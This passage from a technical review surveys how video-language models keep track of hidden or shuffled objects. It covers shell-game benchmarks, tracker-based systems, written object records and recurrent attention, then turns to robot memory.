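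Separate scores measure whether the object still exists, whether it is in the right place and whether it looks the same. Every model did substantially worse once the object left the input view. The position score is the hardest to interpret, because a rider who leaves the picture might turn or stop, and a model can predict the wrong position even if it still represents the rider. He et al. attribute the drop in performance to training videos in which the main object usually stays visible. The container experiment with V-JEPA 2 makes this explanation plausible, since a little training on hidden objects changed what that predictor kept.

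### Training a generator on hidden objects

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a generator on a much larger scale. Its dataset, WROP, has 1.5 million computer-generated clips from 150 scene designs. Ninety designs concern permanence, with objects that pass behind screens or sit in containers that move, turn or swap places. The other 60 concern solidity, such as whether a ball fits through a gap. Each clip stops before the key event, and the model has to generate the rest.

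The researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on these clips and compared it with 13 other systems on 300 new examples from the same designs. Twenty people judged pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them. The trained model came third overall and well ahead of the other three systems that directly continue a clip. In one example, a ball is hidden under one of three identical cups on a turntable, which carries that cup from the front to the back. The trained model generated a video in which the cup at the back was lifted, revealing the ball. Seedance 2.5, a leading commercial generator, showed the table turning correctly but then showed the cup that was now at the front being lifted.

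The trained model did best on objects hidden by a moving screen but ranked eighth on collisions, so it did not become equally good at everything in its training data. The ranking is based on 361 comparisons, about 50 per system, and the confidence intervals of the top four overlap. No other system had trained on these scene designs. The comparison also leaves out Cosmos3-Nano, the model the researchers started from, so it does not show how much of the result came from the training.

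## Writing the state down: reasoning text, trackers and object records

Training can teach a network to keep track of a hidden object in its activations, but what it learns depends heavily on the training clips. Another approach is to record the object's state outside the network, in a form the network can read back.

The advantage follows from the update rule *s*ₜ = *u*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ). If the previous state *s*ₜ₋₁ is already written down, the model only has to read it and apply one change, instead of working through the whole history at once. A game of 50 swaps then becomes 50 short steps, so the limit that Liu and Lee's theorem sets on direct answers doesn't apply. Like a stream summary, a written entry can also remain available after the frames it came from are gone. However, later steps build on an entry even if it is wrong.

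The record can be text the model writes as it reasons, tracks from separate software, or a table of objects and their states.

### Coordinates as reasoning text

Molmo2 could track objects before anyone trained it on the shell game. When told to track something, it writes the object's position every half second, with both coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. But when asked where the Queen of Hearts was at the end of a card game, it answered only "Left", and its accuracy was near chance. Liu and Lee trained it to write the track before answering, a method they call spatiotemporal grounded chain of thought.

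The training used 300 text samples generated by a script, and no video. Each sample contained a request to track an object, an invented track and the matching answer. Only the answer contributed to the training signal, so the model learned to turn the last coordinates into "left", "middle" or "right" while its tracking stayed largely intact. One pass through the samples took three minutes on one A100 processor and raised accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%. The model evidently already had most of the necessary ability but did not use it when answering questions.

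Here is part of the trace for one cup game, with a description added. The first coordinate (*x*) runs from left to right and the second (*y*) from top to bottom.

| Time | *x* | *y* | What the cup is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 216 | 517 | Standing on the left |
| 0.5 s | 204 | 307 | Raised to show the ball |
| 2.0 s | 219 | 554 | Starting to move |
| 3.0 s | 369 | 702 | Halfway to the middle |
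| 4.0 s | 502 | 528 | In the middle |
| 7.5 s | 505 | 528 | Still there after the other two cups have swapped twice |
| 9.0 s | 349 | 385 | Halfway back to the left |
| 10.0 s | 217 | 546 | On the left |
| 11.0 s | 369 | 706 | Halfway to the middle |
| 12.0 s | 505 | 528 | In the middle |

The model then answered "middle".

At 3.0 seconds the cup is neither on the left nor in the middle, so neither word describes its position well. A model that writes "the left and middle cups swap" must recognise a two-second movement as a whole and identify both cups, whereas a model that writes coordinates only has to find the cup nearest to the last written position. During the swaps in this trace, the cup moves at most about 135 units between entries, while neighbouring cups are about 290 units apart. Since 2 × 135 is less than 290, the continuity condition described earlier ensures that the nearest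 cup is the right one. Liu and Lee add that models which list swaps in words often give rough times, such as 0:01 to 0:02, although real movements can start or end between whole seconds.

This explanation is plausible, but Liu and Lee did not train the same model to write "left" and "right" for comparison. Several models that failed with pictures could follow ten swaps described in writing, so the difficulty lies in putting the movement into words correctly, not in the words themselves.

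The method needs a continuous path to follow, and on MET-Bench's still images it scored 33.6%, which is chance level. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* reports that its score on cup games fell from 92% with five swaps to 70% with 16. A constant error rate per swap would predict about 78% with 16 swaps, so most of the decline may come from having more chances to make a mistake.

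Molmo2 with the extra training also failed on real cup games. Yang and colleagues measured 32.7% on the 107 filtered clips, about the same as without that training. In these clips the hands cross, and the answer also depends on the person's viewpoint, which the cup's coordinates do not show.

Some errors are easy to spot in the written traces. In one cup game, the trace shows the cup moving from the right almost to the left between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds, then back on the right at 4.0 seconds. The four entries from 4.0 to 5.5 seconds repeat the previous four digit for digit, which suggests that the model was copying its own text. In a card game, the trace skips from 1.0 to 4.5 seconds, long enough to miss a whole swap. A program could flag both errors from the text alone, but it could not supply the correct positions.

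### A separate tracker

SAM 2 is a video tracker: given an object marked in one frame, it outlines the same object in the others. It is good at following things but does not know which of them a question is about. Yang and colleagues' system, Track, Then Bind, leaves the following to SAM 2.1 and uses a video-language model, without further training, to identify the target. For a cup game it works like this:

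1. **Plan.** The model watches the clip at two frames per second and lists the ball, the cups that might hide it, and whose left and right the question means.
2. **Track.** The model draws boxes around these objects in a few frames, and SAM 2.1 follows each one through the video. If tracks overlap or break off, the tracker runs again on more frames.
3. **Find the moment.** The program looks for an evidence moment, usually just before the ball's own track disappears.
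4. **Bind.** The program numbers the cups in a three-second clip around that moment and asks the model which number the ball is under just after it is hidden. If it found no such moment, it numbers the cups in the whole video and asks the same question.
5. **Read out.** The program writes down the final left-to-right order of the tracks, and the model answers from that text without seeing the video again.

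This solved every game in VET-Bench with Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time while keeping the tracks the same. Scores are percentages.

| Version, all with Qwen3-VL-8B | Cups | Cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 28.0 | 28.0 | 33.6 |
| Numbered tracks drawn on the video, original question asked | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| Model asked where the target is at the end | 28.0 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
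| Written facts supplied, but with the video as well | 38.0 | 72.0 | 46.7 |
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 51.4 |

The choice of which moment to ask about made a large difference. The model has to follow the shuffle to say which cup holds the ball at the end, but it only has to recognise one simple scene to say which cup held the ball just after it disappeared. In a kitchen with two identical closed pots, it would be better to ask which numbered pot the garlic went into at 1:00.

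But most of the benefit came from the wording of the question. In real cup games, the program located the moment automatically in only 21% of clips, because the tracker often lost the small hidden object. Asking the same question about the whole video worked at least as well there, with a score of 53.3%. In the synthetic cup games, however, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 100% with the short clip and 72% without it.

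The fourth row is more surprising. With the same written facts, the model did much worse when it was also given the video, so it must often have used its own mistaken reading of the shuffle instead. The 32B model was affected less, scoring 76% on cups and 96% on cards.

A tracker doesn't help much unless the system uses it well. SpatialClaw, an agent that writes its own code to call a newer tracker, scored 28% on the synthetic cups and 26.2% on the real ones. In one card game, its tracker lost the queen as soon as the card turned face down, because the back looked nothing like the front. Track, Then Bind avoids this by following every card and identifying the queen while it is face up.

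On real cup games, the full system still got 52 of 107 questions wrong. Yang and colleagues traced 38 of these errors to the tracks or the binding answer and seven to confusion about the person's viewpoint. They inspected the 38 by hand and found that the chosen track had never switched to another cup. Either the model had picked the wrong cup at the start, or the tracker had lost one of the other cups, which shifted the count of cups from the left.

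Because of these errors, the strongest models do worse with the system than without it. GPT-6.1 answered 92.5% of the real cup games correctly by itself and 71.0% through the system. Tracks did help it on TOC-Bench, where the program writes a timeline of when each object was visible, hidden or out of the frame, and adds it to the question. This raised GPT-6.1's accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7%, and open models gained between 9 and 18 points. The timeline can include events that fell between the 32 frames the model received.

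*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* measured a score of 83.3% for Track, Then Bind on cup games with 16 swaps. The paper gives no score for the method on the still-image games, because a tracker can't follow an object that jumps to a new place between images.

### A table for the pot

A track shows where a pot is, but not whether it is closed or what it contains. A table can hold both. For the kitchen clip, it might look like this:

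| Time | Event | Lid afterwards | Garlic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Cook puts garlic in the pot | off | in the pot, visible |
| 2:00 | Cook puts the lid on | on | in the pot, hidden |
| 9:10 | Cook lifts the lid | off | in the pot, visible |
| 9:13 | Cook puts the lid back | on | in the pot, hidden |

At 20:00, the model can answer the questions about the lid and the garlic from the last row, and the question about the lift from the third row, without the video.

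*Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes STEMO-Track, a system that builds such a table automatically. It cuts a video into 15-second segments and takes 60 frames from each. A model lists the moving or changing objects in every segment, with a time for each state or action. A program then links the lists, matching objects by appearance and position. It accepts a match only if the two sightings are less than 15 seconds apart, and it pairs each object with at most one other. When a question arrives, a model picks out the relevant entries, and a final model answers from those entries and 64 frames of the video.

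At four frames per second, about 12 frames would show the three-second lift, so sampling would not miss it. Linking is a bigger problem. The garlic disappears at 2:00, and if it comes back into view at 9:10, more than seven minutes later, the program would treat it as a new object. Allowing 30 seconds between sightings instead of 15 lowered accuracy slightly, because the program then merged different objects. Two identical pots would also be hard to tell apart, since the program relies partly on appearance. A longer time limit doesn't solve either problem. The table needs an entry recording where the garlic went.

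### Checking the facts behind an answer

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, so Cao and colleagues also built STEMO-Bench, which tests the facts an answer depends on. Fifty annotators recorded what happens in 88 videos averaging about three minutes. A language model without access to the videos turned these records into 977 yes/no questions, each with supporting sub-questions, and annotators checked the results.

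In one video of a football match, player 22 shoots, player 1 blocks the shot, and then player 10 shoots. The main question is whether player 1 blocks player 10's shot. The sub-questions include whether player 1 blocks player 22's shot and whether player 10 shoots before player 22. A model that correctly answers "no" to the main question but gets the order of the shots wrong probably got the main answer right by luck.

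The original score for this is called consistency. Let *C* be the set of main questions a model answers correctly. If question *i* has *m*ᵢ sub-questions and the model gets *r*ᵢ of them right, then

consistency = (1/|*C*|) × Σ *r*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ, summed over the questions in *C*.

Suppose a model answers two main questions correctly, and gets three of three sub-questions right for one and one of two for the other. Its consistency is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75%. This score excludes main questions the model gets wrong, so a model that answers only ten of 100 main questions correctly scores 100% if it gets every sub-question for those ten right.

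*STRAND* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version from September by largely the same team, therefore uses a stricter main score. *Faithful accuracy* is the share of all main questions for which the model gets both the main answer and every sub-question right. The model in the last example would score 10%.

| System | Main questions | Sub-questions | Consistency | Faithful accuracy |
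|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50.8 | 51.6 | – | 19.1 |
| GPT-5 | 32.5 | 43.2 | 70.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 | 61.7 | 69.9 | 28.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 54.7 | 74.7 | 83.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 45.5 |
| STEMO-Track with Qwen models | 74.0 | 72.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| STEMO-Track with Gemini 3 Flash | 77.1 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 59.4 |

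Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a small open model, has the highest consistency but misses almost half of the main questions, which illustrates the weakness of the older score.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.7% on main questions by itself and 77.1% with the full system, but most of that gain did not come from the object records. When the researchers removed the records and left only the 64 frames, the system still scored 75.7%. Gemini 3 Flash by itself also received 64 frames, so the instructions and settings must account for much of the gap. The ordinary models had 256 tokens to reason and answer, while the system's final model had 512. The shorter limit may have cut off some answers before they reached "yes" or "no", which would also help explain why GPT-5 scored 32.5% on questions where guessing would get about half right.

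The records helped the Qwen version more, raising its score from 66.5% to 74.0%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL at an equal token budget, where its faithful accuracy was 52.8% with the method and 45.1% without it. They acknowledge that they did not test the method without linking objects between segments, so that step's contribution is unknown.

Even with a timed record, the systems had trouble ordering events. The Gemini version correctly answered 78.8% of sub-questions about single facts, but only 61.4% of those about which of two events came first. The Qwen version showed a similar gap.

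### Treating hidden objects as known

STEMO-Track records only visible objects, so a hidden object drops out of its table. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *StateTrace* that video-language models make a similar mistake by treating "invisible" as "unknown". If someone puts a pen in a pencil case and nobody takes it out, a person will say at the end that the pen is in the case. A model that relies on the last frames can't locate it because the pen isn't visible in them.

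The StateTrace system uses SAM 2 to track objects and records what happened when one disappears. If a large enough fraction of the object's last visible outline touched the edge of the picture, the system records that the object left the frame. Otherwise, a model examines the surrounding footage and chooses a cause: inside something, behind something, other or unknown. Where possible, the entry also names the container or the object in the way.

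For the kitchen clip, the entry would be "garlic: inside the pot, from 2:00", and it would remain until a later event changed it. The entry would still be correct if someone carried the pot elsewhere, since the garlic would move with it.

To answer a question, StateTrace retrieves the relevant entries, summarises them, and gives the summary and matching clips to a video-language model. Han and colleagues tested it on HSR-Bench, their own set of 1,427 questions about objects that are partly or fully hidden for some of the video. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

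VideoLLaMA3-7B scored 39.6% by itself and 64.2% with StateTrace. On questions with heavy occlusion, its score rose from 37.3% to 63.3%. Gains for the other models ranged from 15 to 28 points. Two other methods, which select useful parts of the video but keep no record of hidden states, raised VideoLLaMA3-7B's overall score to 42.4% and 46.2%.

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from recording why an object disappeared. Han and colleagues tested the system without that step only on general video tests. On LongVideoBench, for instance, removing it lowered VideoLLaMA3-7B's score from 64.5% to 61.2%, a loss of most of the 4.7 points that the whole system had added. The HSR-Bench clips also come from collections made to test software that outlines objects in video, so they may suit a system built on such software. All the models tested were small and open, and a stronger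 model might gain less, as GPT-6.1 did with Yang and colleagues' timelines.

### How one wrong entry spreads

A program builds these tables once and uses them for every question, so a single mistake can affect many answers. The effect depends on what is wrong. This is what the kitchen table would give at 20:00 after various errors, with wrong answers in bold:

| Error | Garlic in the pot? | Lid on? | Lid lifted after minute five? |
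|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| The 9:13 entry is missing | yes | **no** | yes |
| The 9:10 and 9:13 entries are missing | yes | yes | **no** |
| The 1:00 entry is missing and no later entry mentions garlic | **no** | yes | yes |
| An invented entry at 9:11: cook takes the garlic out | **no** | yes | yes |

If the 9:13 entry is missing, every later answer about the lid is wrong. But almost any later frame shows the closed pot, so a system that checks the table against the video can correct the error. The invented entry is worse because the lid goes back on two seconds later, so no later frame shows the mistake. A model might produce this entry after seeing a hand near the open pot, and every later answer that depends on the garlic, such as whether the finished dish contains any, will be wrong.

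A single recording error does the most damage when objects are shuffled. If the cook swaps identical pots and the table names the wrong pair once, even correct later entries start from the wrong positions, unless a second mistake happens to cancel the first. If each entry is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 20 entries in a row are all correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The lid's state depends only on its latest change, so only that entry has to be correct.

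Nguyen and colleagues damaged the record in two ways, and the results show that the models use it and can do worse with a bad record than with none. When one entry that a question depended on was removed, accuracy on those questions was 51.2%, about what guessing would give. When the entries were put in scrambled order, the Gemini version scored 65.3%, ten points lower than with no record, and the Qwen version scored 54.1%, twelve points lower.

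Checking against the video can also fail, since seeing the shuffle again misled Qwen3-VL-8B even when its written facts were correct. A more cautious approach would be to recheck only what a single frame can show, such as whether the lid is on, and rely on the written record for the garlic.

### What the records cost

The coordinate trace takes the least computation of these records. The model writes it in one call, using an average of 368 tokens per VET-Bench video. Track, Then Bind needs far more computation. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a 12-second cup-game clip took 19 calls and about 110 seconds, and tracking took up more than half of that time. Most calls were short because the model looked at one frame at a time to find the objects.

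STEMO-Track takes longer to prepare a video than to answer each question about it. For *M* segments and *Q* questions, it makes *M* + 2*Q* calls, while a model that answers directly makes *Q*. The test videos have about 12 segments and 40 questions each, counting sub-questions, so STEMO-Track makes about 92 calls per video instead of 40. It also processes about 958,000 input tokens per video instead of 654,000. The Qwen version spent 18.4 seconds preparing each video and 2.9 seconds on each question. Qwen3.5-27B took 2.8 seconds per question when answering directly.

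For the 20-minute kitchen clip, the same settings would produce 80 segments and 4,800 frames. At the 256 tokens per frame that Nguyen and colleagues assume, building the table would take about 1.2 million tokens before any question was asked. Answering all three pot questions would take 86 calls in total, compared with three direct calls. That much computation isn't worthwhile for a few questions about one clip, but it could make sense for a household assistant that answers questions about the same kitchen all day.

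## Carrying the state inside the network

A written record helps because the model reads the previous state back in before applying the next change. A network can do the same without writing anything through *recurrence*, where the state it computes at one moment becomes part of its input at the next. The number of updates then grows with the length of the video, whereas an ordinary transformer that answers directly can make only as many as its number of layers allows.

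Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue for this approach in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. They consider a chain of thought wasteful for routine updates, noting that people reading a novel don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. They also explain that transformers do so well without recurrence because they can often look up the moment that contains the answer. Such a lookup works for the garlic but not for a shuffled ball.

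In November 2026, *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* presented RecurrentVLM, a version of Qwen3.5-4B with recurrence in its attention layers. It answers with a single token and can follow the ball through games much longer than those it was trained on.

### Reading a layer's output instead of its input

RecurrentVLM processes a video in groups of frames. In cup and card videos, a group is two consecutive frames, which cover a quarter of a second. In still-image games, each picture of a swap is a group.

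Let *x*ⱼ be what an attention layer receives for token *j*, and *z*ⱼ what it passes on after the attention step and the small network, called an MLP, that follows. In a standard layer, the key and value that later tokens read come from the input:

*k*ⱼ = *W*ₖ*x*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵥ*x*ⱼ,

where *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are learned matrices. (A rescaling of the vectors is left out here.) Later frames can therefore read what the layer received at token *j*, but not what it worked out from it. Once a frame group is finished, RecurrentVLM replaces these keys and values with new ones from the output:

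*k*ⱼ = *W*ₖ*z*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵥ*z*ⱼ.

The matrices are the same, so the change adds no parameters. Tokens within the current group still use the input versions for one another, because their outputs don't exist yet. If *x*ₜ and *z*ₜ now stand for the whole of group *t*, the layer computes

*z*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁).

This resembles the update rule for state tracking, with the new frames supplying the change and the earlier outputs supplying the state.

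Suppose a ball starts on the left and three pictures show three swaps:

| Group | Swap, in the input *x* | Last position, read from earlier tokens | New position, in the output *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left–middle | left | middle |
| 2 | middle–right | middle | right |
| 3 | left–right | right | left |

In RecurrentVLM, one layer can do all of this because each row's output supplies the value that the next row reads. In a standard layer, group 2 could read only "left–middle" from group 1's values, and the result "middle" would become readable only one layer higher. The developers think this is how the running result moves up through a standard model until no layers remain.

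Linear probes suggest that the trained model works roughly as in the table. At the input of its fourth attention layer, a probe could read the current swap every time but did no better than chance on the ball's position. After the attention step, a probe could read the ball's previous position every time, and after the MLP it could read the new position 99% of the time.

The idea comes from *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to text and recomputed the keys and values after every token. In its tests with 300 million parameters, a six-layer recurrent model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer. But the model has to process tokens one at a time during training, which slows it down. RecurrentVLM's developers estimated that recurrence at every token would make each of their model's training steps about 50 times slower,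 so they didn't try it. With one update per frame group, a step took 2.5 times as long as without recurrence.

### Learning one update at a time

During training, RecurrentVLM has to name the ball's position after every frame group as well as at the end. The training loss adds up the errors:

loss = −log *p*(final answer) − Σₜ log *p*(correct position after group *t*).

At test time, the model gives only the final answer. When trained without the intermediate labels, it scored near chance on both MET-Bench (33.8%) and VET-Bench.

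Training a recurrent network usually means tracing each error back through a long chain of earlier updates, which is slow and often unstable. Because every group had a label, the developers could trace errors back through only eight groups, or two seconds of video, the length of one swap in the cup games. The state still passed forward through the whole game. In effect, the model learned a single update and applied it repeatedly.

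The model learned this update suddenly. Its loss on still-image games barely moved for about the first 1,200 of the 2,500 training steps, then fell almost to zero within 300. Accuracy on 50-swap games was 35% at step 1,000, 86% at step 1,500 and 99% at the end. The developers checked how often the model's answer after a swap matched its previous answer with that swap applied. This rose from 28% at step 1,000 to 92% at step 1,240, when the model could still track only about 25 swaps. So the model began updating its previous answer before it could do so reliably over a long game.

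### Longer games

Like the version without recurrence, RecurrentVLM was trained on cup and card videos with at most eight swaps and still-image games with at most 30. It scored 100% on VET-Bench, 99.6% on MET-Bench and 91% on cup games with 16 swaps. In still-image games, it scored 98% with 30 swaps, 99% with 50 and 84% with 100.

At a constant error rate, a model that scores 99% after 50 swaps should score about 98% after 100. The actual drop at 100 swaps is larger, so errors must have become more frequent. Each score comes from only 100 games, but a gap of 14 points is too large to be chance. Recurrence removed the fixed limit on the number of updates, but some updates were still wrong.

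In the still-image games with three or five cups and up to three balls, the recurrent model scored between 87% and 100% at 50 swaps, compared with at most 44% for the ordinary model. Five is the smallest number of objects to which Liu and Lee's theorem applies.

### Other ways to add recurrence

The improvement might have come from more computation, so the developers added three other mechanisms to Qwen3.5-4B and trained each with the same data and labels. Scores are percentages, and chance is 33%.

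| Version | Training time per step | VET-Bench | MET-Bench | Cups, 16 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 1.0× | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| Whole model run twice | 1.8× | 100 | 57.4 | 31 | 42 |
| Negative eigenvalues | 1.0× | 94.0 | 98.8 | 30 | 49 |
| Memory tokens | 6.8× | 36.0 | 69.6 | 35 | 34 |
| RecurrentVLM | 2.5× | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

Running the model twice passes every token through the same layers again. Mozer and colleagues explain why this can't support tracking of unlimited length. All the tokens move up through the layers together, so each new state still has to sit in a higher layer than the last, and the second pass only adds a fixed amount of depth. The developers measured about two swaps per attention layer in the ordinary model, and at that rate two passes should be enough for roughly 20 swaps. But the looped model did worse than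 the ordinary one on games with ten. The training evidently didn't make good use of the extra depth, so the result is weak evidence about what a better-trained looped model could do.

The second alternative changes the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-4B that were already recurrent. These layers, called Gated DeltaNet, keep a memory of fixed size and multiply it by a matrix at each token. Ignoring a fading factor, the matrix is *I* − *βkk*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, *k* is a key vector of length 1 and *β* sets how strongly to overwrite. Suppose two entries of the memory stand for "ball on the left" and "ball in the middle", and *k* = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix then multiplies the difference between the entries by 1 − *β*. Swapping the entries reverses that difference, which requires a factor of −1, or *β* = 2. But *β* normally lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can shrink or erase the difference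 but can't reverse it.

The factor 1 − *β* is one of the matrix's eigenvalues. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved that without a negative or complex eigenvalue, such a network can't determine whether an arbitrarily long sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, which is the same problem as a two-cup shell game. They proposed letting *β* go up to 2, which requires no extra computation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) had already shown that a linear recurrence can combine permutations in a single layer if its matrix depends on the input.

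In the comparison, this change raised the MET-Bench score from 91.6% to 98.8% but gave only 49% at 50 swaps. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) offer a possible reason in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. Suppose the memory is at point A when the ball is on the left and at point B when it is on the right. After a series of swaps that cancel out, a correct update must return A to A and B to B. A linear update that does this also returns every point on the line between them to itself. A memory that has drifted a third of the way from A to B therefore stays there, and further errors add to the drift. A nonlinear update can pull it back to A.

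Chung and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of up to 60 permutations of three items. Two-layer Gated DeltaNet networks stayed above 90% accuracy up to length 200, and simple nonlinear networks did so up to 1,000, the longest tested. One linear design also reached 1,000, so linear updates don't always fail early. RecurrentVLM's updates are nonlinear, which makes error correction possible, but its mistakes at 100 swaps show that the correction is incomplete.

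Memory tokens come from *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), which splits a long text into segments and adds a few extra tokens to each. The outputs of these tokens in one segment become inputs to the next. The state therefore has to pass through the whole network before the next segment can start, which is why training is slow. In RecurrentVLM, a frame group waits only for the previous group in the same layer. Memory tokens can in principle carry a ball's position, so they probably score near chance on VET-Bench because they are hard to train. RecurrentVLM has the advantage of reusing keys and values that the pretrained model can already read.

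### Where the ball is stored

To test whether the model uses the position the probes found, the developers ran two games, A and B. Midway through A, they replaced its stored keys and values with those from B, then let A continue. In 98% of cases, the later answers followed the ball from game B. Copying only the latest frame group had the same effect in 83% of cases. Copying the memory of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers never changed the answers to B's.

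They then switched off recurrence in parts of the trained model. With recurrence only in the first four attention layers, the model still named the ball's position correctly after 98.8% of swaps 31 to 50. Switching off recurrence in just the fourth layer lowered accuracy to 37.7%. So the ball's position is stored mainly in the fourth attention layer, even though all eight had to be recurrent during training for the model to learn both kinds of game.

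Because each group stores the ball's position again, the model needs few old frames. When it could read only the last eight groups, it scored 98% on VET-Bench and 97% on 16-swap cup games, although the frames that showed the ball would normally have left this window long before the end. When it could read only the last four groups, or one second of video, its accuracy on VET-Bench fell to 38%, perhaps because no window contained a complete swap.

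### The loss of earlier detail

To test the effect on ordinary questions, the developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on real videos from the Perception Test, with and without recurrence.

| Kind of question | Questions | Without recurrence | With recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial action | 104 | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Object attributes | 98 | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| State recognition | 166 | 76.5% | 79.5% |
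| Task completion | 166 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Action counting | 138 | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Feature matching | 153 | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| Object recognition | 252 | 85.3% | 78.2% |
| Order of events | 299 | 77.6% | 69.9% |

The developers describe the four categories that improved as questions about the state after an action, and the four that got worse as questions about an earlier moment. They conclude that recurrence keeps the latest state and overwrites earlier details. The losses are better established than the gains. The 5.8-point gain on adversarial actions is a difference of six questions, while the 7.7-point loss on the order of events is a difference of 23. The drop in counting also doesn't fit the explanation well, since a recurrent model could carry a running count as part of its state, though this one apparently didn't learn to.

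A proof by Oncescu and colleagues suggests why detail gets lost. The proof shows that a recurrent transformer can approximately imitate an ordinary one, but its construction makes the recurrent network three times as wide. The extra width leaves room for a protected copy of each layer's input, which later tokens can still read. RecurrentVLM has the same width as the original model and may not have learned to preserve such copies.

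In the pot example, this trade-off makes "Is the lid on now?" easier to answer than "Did the cook lift the lid after minute five?" Each update passes on information like the lid's state at 20:00. The lift at 9:10 left that state unchanged, so a model that stores only the current state need not record it. Storing both sets of keys and values might preserve the lift, but would take twice the memory.

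Recurrence also takes extra time. On one RTX A5000 processor, RecurrentVLM took 1.2 seconds to answer a question about a 12-second video, compared with 1.0 second without recurrence. For a 128-second video, it took 18.4 seconds instead of 10.6. Peak memory use was the same.

### Recurrence in other video models

Most other recurrent video-language models of 2025 and 2026 use recurrence to fit more video into limited memory. *TimeViper* (2025) combines attention with recurrent layers called Mamba and can process more than 10,000 frames. In their usual form, Mamba layers have no negative eigenvalues, so they can't track even two cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

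Another group of models stores the past in the weights of a small network, which keeps training while the video plays. Each new set of frames updates these "fast weights" so that the network returns the right value for a given key. Later frames query the updated network. *StreamTTT* (2026) uses such a network for older footage and a sliding window for recent frames. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) uses one to accumulate spatial information, alongside layers that can still attend to the whole context. *LongVU-TTT* (2026) uses the updates to choose important frames, because frames that bring a visual change tend to cause larger or different updates. Lifting a lid might cause such an update, but so might any movement by the cook.

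*Video Detective* (2025) passes memory tokens from one video segment to the next, keeps what seems relevant to the question, and answers from the stored tokens alone. This method needs the question before processing the video, so it wouldn't suit a household assistant that gets the question only at the end.

These designs could help a model remember that garlic went into a pot. But following a series of swaps is harder than remembering an association, and *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* includes none of these designs in its comparison.

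The closest independent test of swaps used a system without language. *The Role of Recurrent Memory in Event-Based Vision* (Xiang, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) added several kinds of recurrent memory to the same object detector and tested it on event-camera recordings from a moving car. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so a car that stops moving almost disappears. For objects that produced few events, the detector scored 21.5 out of 100 without memory, 46.0 with the simplest memory and about 52 with Gated DeltaNet or a close relative.

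In their synthetic shell game, two of three identical discs repeatedly swapped places. Only models with Gated DeltaNet or its relative followed the target, while models with the other memories kept giving the target's starting position. Accuracy fell as the number of swaps grew, but models with a deeper stack of recurrent layers stayed accurate through more swaps. The same memories did best at both tasks, although remembering a parked car doesn't require tracking swaps. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether one ability explains the other.

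### From cups to a kitchen

RecurrentVLM has not yet been tested on long household video. Its shell-game tests used the same kinds of synthetic clips as its training, so it had already learned to recognise swaps that looked just like those in the tests. Recurrence doesn't prevent the recognition errors that Yu and colleagues found, and a model that misidentifies an event will carry the wrong state forward.

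A kitchen also has long periods in which the state must stay the same. At four frame groups per second, the garlic is under the lid for 1,720 groups between 2:00 and 9:10. If the model relied only on the latest group and each update had a 99.9% chance of keeping the information about the garlic, that information would last until 9:10 only 18% of the time. Sampling one frame per second would cut the number of groups to 215 and raise the figure to 81%, but fewer frames would then show the lift. Attention to older groups could also help. A simple test of the problem would leave the cups motionless for several minutes between two swaps.

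Training labels would be harder to obtain too. The program that generates a shell game can record the ball's position at every moment, and the question will always be about the ball. For kitchen videos, people would have to label the state of every object that a user might ask about. HD-EPIC's records of object movements could supply some of these labels.

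## Robots that must remember what they have done

A robot acts on its mistakes, whereas a model's wrong answer about a video doesn't change the footage. If a robot loses track of having salted the soup, it salts it again, and no later frame will show that anything went wrong.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many use only the latest image. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, π0.6 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, on a task in which a person puts an object in one of four drawers. The model opened the right drawer 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder, it was right half the time.

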